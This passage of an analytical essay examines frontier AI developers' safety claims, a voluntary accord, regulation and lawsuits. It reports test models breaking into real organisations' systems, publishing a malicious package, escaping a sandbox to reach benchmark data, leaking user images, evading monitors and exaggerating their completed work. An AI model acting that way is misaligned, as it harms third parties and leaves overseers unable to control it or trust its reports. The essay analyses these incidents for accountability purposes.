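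As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets them out, the companies accepted four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
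- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies that signed the AI accord "understand that they have to self-police". He called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks.

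The accord's wording supports both sides. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories wrote that companies "should" set up the controls, but also that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. Critics can hold the companies to that public promise, but they would have difficulty finding conduct that breaks it. The accord has no deadlines, standards or definition of an auditor, so a company could satisfy it with a small team and a sympathetic consultant. By contrast, critics who accused Google in 2025 of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro could point to a missing document.

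Voluntary promises of this kind had a precedent. In 2023 the Biden administration collected commitments from leading developers and then from eight more, as recorded in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump's accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

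AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that this line states the accord's main purpose. If Congress copies the accord, the six signatories will have written rules they already follow, and smaller developers will have to pay to build the same systems. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise called the large developers' safety campaign a way to keep competitors out.

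The companies would clearly gain from such a law, but the accord is weak evidence that they planned it. AI Central itself says they spent September asking for binding oversight and then signed something weaker. OpenAI had just backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A company would want such a law whether it was trying to shut out rivals or sincerely wanted them under the same checks. The voluntary text fits Trump's stated preference for light regulation better than it fits either theory about the companies.

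### Whether warnings advertise

Claims that a model is dangerous can also help sell it. A security company that learns OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking also learns that Astra is extremely good at finding flaws in software, which is a skill it wants to buy. When Anthropic reserves a less restricted version of a model for vetted customers, it lets everyone else know that something stronger exists. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk has had unusually few drawbacks for Anthropic and has set it apart from its competitors, while the company built the technology faster.

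Critics of Anthropic can point to September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development and the company released a new version of Opus ten days later. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

The main reply is that some of this caution is expensive. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter, so delays matter. If that share also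 held in the third quarter, when Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion, newer models brought in roughly $4.5 billion a month. Most customers would keep paying for the older model during a delay, but losing even a tenth of one month's revenue from newer models would cost about $450 million.

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for nearly two weeks in September. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule kept some regulated customers away. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. If Anthropic's own descriptions of the models contributed to the department's decision, any promotional value they had came at a high financial cost.

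These sacrifices show that the caution is more than talk, but not that it was selfless. Guarding a model against theft protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and OpenAI's pause followed a containment failure that it would have wanted to avoid repeating. Warnings that require sacrifices may even make better advertising, since people are more inclined to believe them.

A more useful test is whether a warning makes the product look good, as a high hacking score does. The sales value is much harder to see in Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 often presented guesses as facts and exaggerated how much work it had finished, or in OpenAI's admission that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. A developer that reports such faults as prominently as its models' dangerous capabilities is probably doing more than marketing.

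### Who counts as an expert, and on which harms

In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name "boundary work" to the way scientists describe science to separate it from something else, usually when money, authority or independence is at stake. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted public support for research. When Tyndall's rivals were clergymen, he described science as practical and based on observation. When they were engineers and mechanics, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose whichever one set science apart from his current rivals.

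Everybody agrees that independent experts should check AI models, but each proposal defines those experts differently. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an American-led standards body like the one that oversees stockbrokers. Amodei wanted evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. Musk wanted developers, including several Chinese ones, to test each other's models. Under Musk's plan the experts would be rivals, who have the skill to find faults but also a reason to exaggerate them.

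Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wanted measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a duty to fix faults. Her proposal would require both technical skill and someone with the authority to act on the results.

Developers also decide which harms count as safety issues, as OpenAI did when it moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic described a wider range of harms to investors than its capability thresholds cover. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that the company's filing for investors listed possible effects on users' "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" and said that risks to children could be particularly acute. The thresholds cover such things as novel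 weapons and automated research, but contain nothing comparable for the mental health of users such as lonely teenagers.

Leaving some harms out of a framework can be sensible. A framework that covered every possible harm would leave staff without priorities, and a weapon that could kill millions deserves its own threshold. Scale is a fair reason to leave out small harms, but developers have to apply it consistently. A mental health effect too slight to notice in one person could still be large across all of a chatbot's users.

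Critics also draw boundaries around what counts as a safety concern. When Anthropic announced that sustained cruelty towards Claude would break its usage policy, Olson objected in *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings* that concern for the model's welfare distracted from cybersecurity and proper limits. That may be right about where the company spends its effort, but it doesn't settle whether Claude's welfare matters.

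### What disclosure does to trust

Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. He cited no evidence, and there seems to be very little. No good experiment appears to have tested whether reading a system card makes people trust a model more, or trust it more accurately.

The closest evidence is about explanations of software, not claims about its safety. In 2016 René Kizilcec reported an experiment with 103 students in an online course, where an algorithm adjusted the grades students gave each other. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how it worked. Students who were also given more detail about their own marks did not show this benefit. So disclosing more may not increase trust, but the study was small, and its results about grades may not apply to claims about risks such as biological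 weapons.

Share prices are a cruder test. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on 19 November, after 93 pages of warnings, so investors evidently weren't frightened off. They may have dismissed the warnings as legal routine, read them as signs of a powerful product, or cared mostly about revenue, and the price doesn't show which.

A researcher could run an inexpensive experiment to test the theory that safety warnings work as advertising against other explanations. She would give business buyers the same test results in three wordings, one like a product page, one like a system card with its qualifiers, and one that stressed the danger. She would ask how safe and how capable they thought the model was, and whether they would buy it. If the warning made buyers think the model was more capable without making them less willing to buy it, that would be the first direct evidence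 for the advertising theory.

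## What incidents, laws and lawsuits do to a claim

Most people who rely on a safety claim never learn whether it was right. Sometimes an accident or a court case reveals facts that the developer didn't have, or didn't share, when it made the claim. To check the claim against those facts, a reader needs its exact wording and date, the date the trouble began, and an account of who noticed the trouble and what the developer changed afterwards. The date the trouble began matters more than the date of disclosure, because the developer may have repeated the claim for months after it became false.

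Readers also have to consider what the claim covered and what the developer could have checked at the time. For example, a hacking incident isn't evidence against Anthropic's claim that its model can't replace a biologist with rare expertise.

### Test machines that were online

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, arguing that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, showed little misaligned behaviour. On 30 July it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice machine to find hidden text. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments,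 had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

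Anthropic searched for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. It found all three within two days of starting to search 141,006 test runs, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's routine monitoring had little chance of catching the incidents, because it sampled only 0.2% of the category of internal traffic that included the tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When monitoring this sparse raises no alarm, readers learn very little about what the models are doing.

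Anthropic later had to revise two of the claims it made on 30 July. One was the number of incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It was the oldest incident and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

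Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that the models had believed their targets were simulated. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

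These findings show that Anthropic's June claim was too broad for the tests behind it, not that Anthropic misreported its results. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic had also claimed in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked for the logs and didn't get them. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate the claim without the logs, and that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and tested its claim. It found that Fable 5's hacking filters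 would have stopped the three original incidents. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now runs a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact that may turn out to be false.

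Press accounts need the same checking. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction with Anthropic's account that someone had left the connection open, so the models did not "escape".

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are supposed to cover everyone except users it has approved. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted exempt users. It repeated this in its February 2026 risk report, which described the exempt users as up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

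The August report gave a very different account. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, about five times the number at the life sciences company, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a would-be weapon maker with modest skills.

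A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of suspicious messages, so none reached a reviewer. Anthropic checked that its filters worked uniformly by sending identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, but those tests could not catch a setting that applied only to contractors. In February, about nine months into this outage, the company wrote that it expected filter outages to be rare and would regard one as worse than a period when a working jailbreak was available.

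Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent to find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of possibly dual-use conversations. That is fairly reassuring, though reading flagged transcripts can't show how many dangerous ones the model missed.

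Anthropic revised its February rating to low, explaining that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It published the correction four months after the gap closed. The claim about vetting was already false for about 50,000 people when Anthropic repeated it, though no harm is known to have followed. Anthropic also admitted that other, similar problems are now more likely to exist, which is a more useful revision than the new rating. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry, and suspects that people who get past the filters may often have found a route the filters don't cover.

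### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had used an unknown software flaw to leave a sealed environment and compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. One agent entered a third party's system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. According to Casar, the company acknowledged in it that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but that nobody had escalated the finding.

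OpenAI's explanation changed much as Anthropic's did. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that OpenAI first treated the matter mainly as a security breach, and later as part of a wider pattern of models using misaligned strategies to finish hard tasks. Both companies first put most of the blame on infrastructure, which is easier to fix than a model's character. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to treat a developer's first account of an incident as provisional.

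On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those users had not opted out of having their data used for training, but that did not mean they had agreed to have their images published.

### Laws built on the developers' own documents

Lawmakers have begun to regulate the safety frameworks that developers used to write voluntarily. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. As enacted, it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

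New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Its requirements were set to begin in January 2027, so the state has had little to enforce. In the European Union, the AI Act is the binding law, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI is one accepted way to comply with it. Developers who sign the code promise to write a framework and apply it. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but still has to satisfy the Act. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a much stronger threat than California's.

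All three regimes leave most of the content to the companies. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's transparency page presents the two documents side by side. When Anthropic says it followed its framework, readers need to know which one it means, because the company could break a promise in the detailed policy without breaking the law. A false public statement about keeping that promise might still fall under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

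Such disputes are hard to settle, as Gallagher's examples show. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber capability, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

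No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a developer under any of these laws. Developers may be complying, the rules may be easy to satisfy, or investigations may still be under way. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher quotes, defends the flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but points to accounting, where an expert body sets the rules for companies and a federal regulator oversees that body.

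### What counts as deceptive

American consumer law can apply to claims about AI without a specific statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has a settled test for deception. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does, such as whether they buy the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

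A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Evidence found later doesn't count, so a true claim can still break the rule. For example, Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research could break it, because the rating was probably right but rested mainly on a flawed staff survey.

Materiality is the hard part of applying the test to safety documents. "Robust safeguards" on a product page is aimed at buyers, but is vague enough that a company could call it ordinary sales talk. "We manually vet these users" is precise, and it was wrong for about 50,000 people, but few customers choose a chatbot because of how Anthropic screens contractors. A claim such as "agents run in isolated environments" would be both precise and material if made to a business about to give those agents its files.

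To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. General fear of advanced AI would not meet this test.

### The cases so far

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Officials cited by Brinsa say it began before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the incidents didn't prompt it, though they will feature in the records the agency collects. The FTC also plans to ask METR for information.

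Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas, which it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Together, these would let the agency compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

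On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts under its own consumer protection law. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) names Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and quotes Iowa's attorney general. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately, while undermining safety for profit.

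OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. On rogue agents, it said it is reviewing what it calls misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident. The allegations may all concern events before OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, which may matter to its defence. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. On 4 December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still described the states' case as allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

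Materiality is easier to argue in these suits than for a claim about contractors, since a parent who believes ChatGPT is safe may let a child use it. The states would still have to identify particular statements and show that they were misleading. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand drafts, test logs and internal messages, records that a researcher following Bloor would want but can seldom get.

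On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they allege unfair business practices under California law and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case is at an early stage and the claims are unproven. A court may well hesitate to stop an industry because of a harm that has not happened, and the FTC's unfairness test has the same difficulty.

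### Whether liability makes developers careful or quiet

The states attack OpenAI's reassurances, and the nonprofits use the companies' warnings as evidence. A lawyer who reads both complaints might advise a client to publish fewer reassurances and fewer warnings, and evidence from other industries suggests that companies do respond this way.

Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies that faced 827 lawsuits over what they had told investors, and found in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* that the companies gave investors less information after the suits. A 1995 law gave American companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that came with proper warnings. Technology and drug companies then published more forecasts, according to *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology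 Firms* by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001). Safety claims resemble these forecasts because they are partly predictions and mostly voluntary.

The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop, but it evidently didn't cause a surge in lawsuits. In aviation, American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

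The evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic wrote a thin framework for the law and kept the detailed one voluntary, which looks like a response to fear of liability. It also withheld logs from Casar. But in August it published the filter gap, which Mowshowitz points out it did not have to disclose. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that complying with a future federal law should not by itself protect developers from liability under state law.

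Penalties can also distort a company's findings. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But a law that punished companies for admitting danger would create the same pressure, including at companies with fewer scruples.

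Liability is likely to help most when it punishes developers for false reassurance and unreported incidents, and to do the most damage when it punishes them for honest admissions. SB 53 partly reflects this by requiring incident reports and excusing reasonable statements made in good faith. A broad lawsuit that treats every warning as an admission of fault punishes developers for being honest.

Readers may be able to see the effect before any court rules by comparing system cards from before and after 14 October. Lawyers would be likely to remove details such as the number of trials, the score that would have changed the verdict, and failures that nobody outside the company had noticed. One less detailed card would prove little, since the developer may have retired a saturated test. If several companies dropped the same details while still running the tests, fear of lawsuits would be a good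 explanation.
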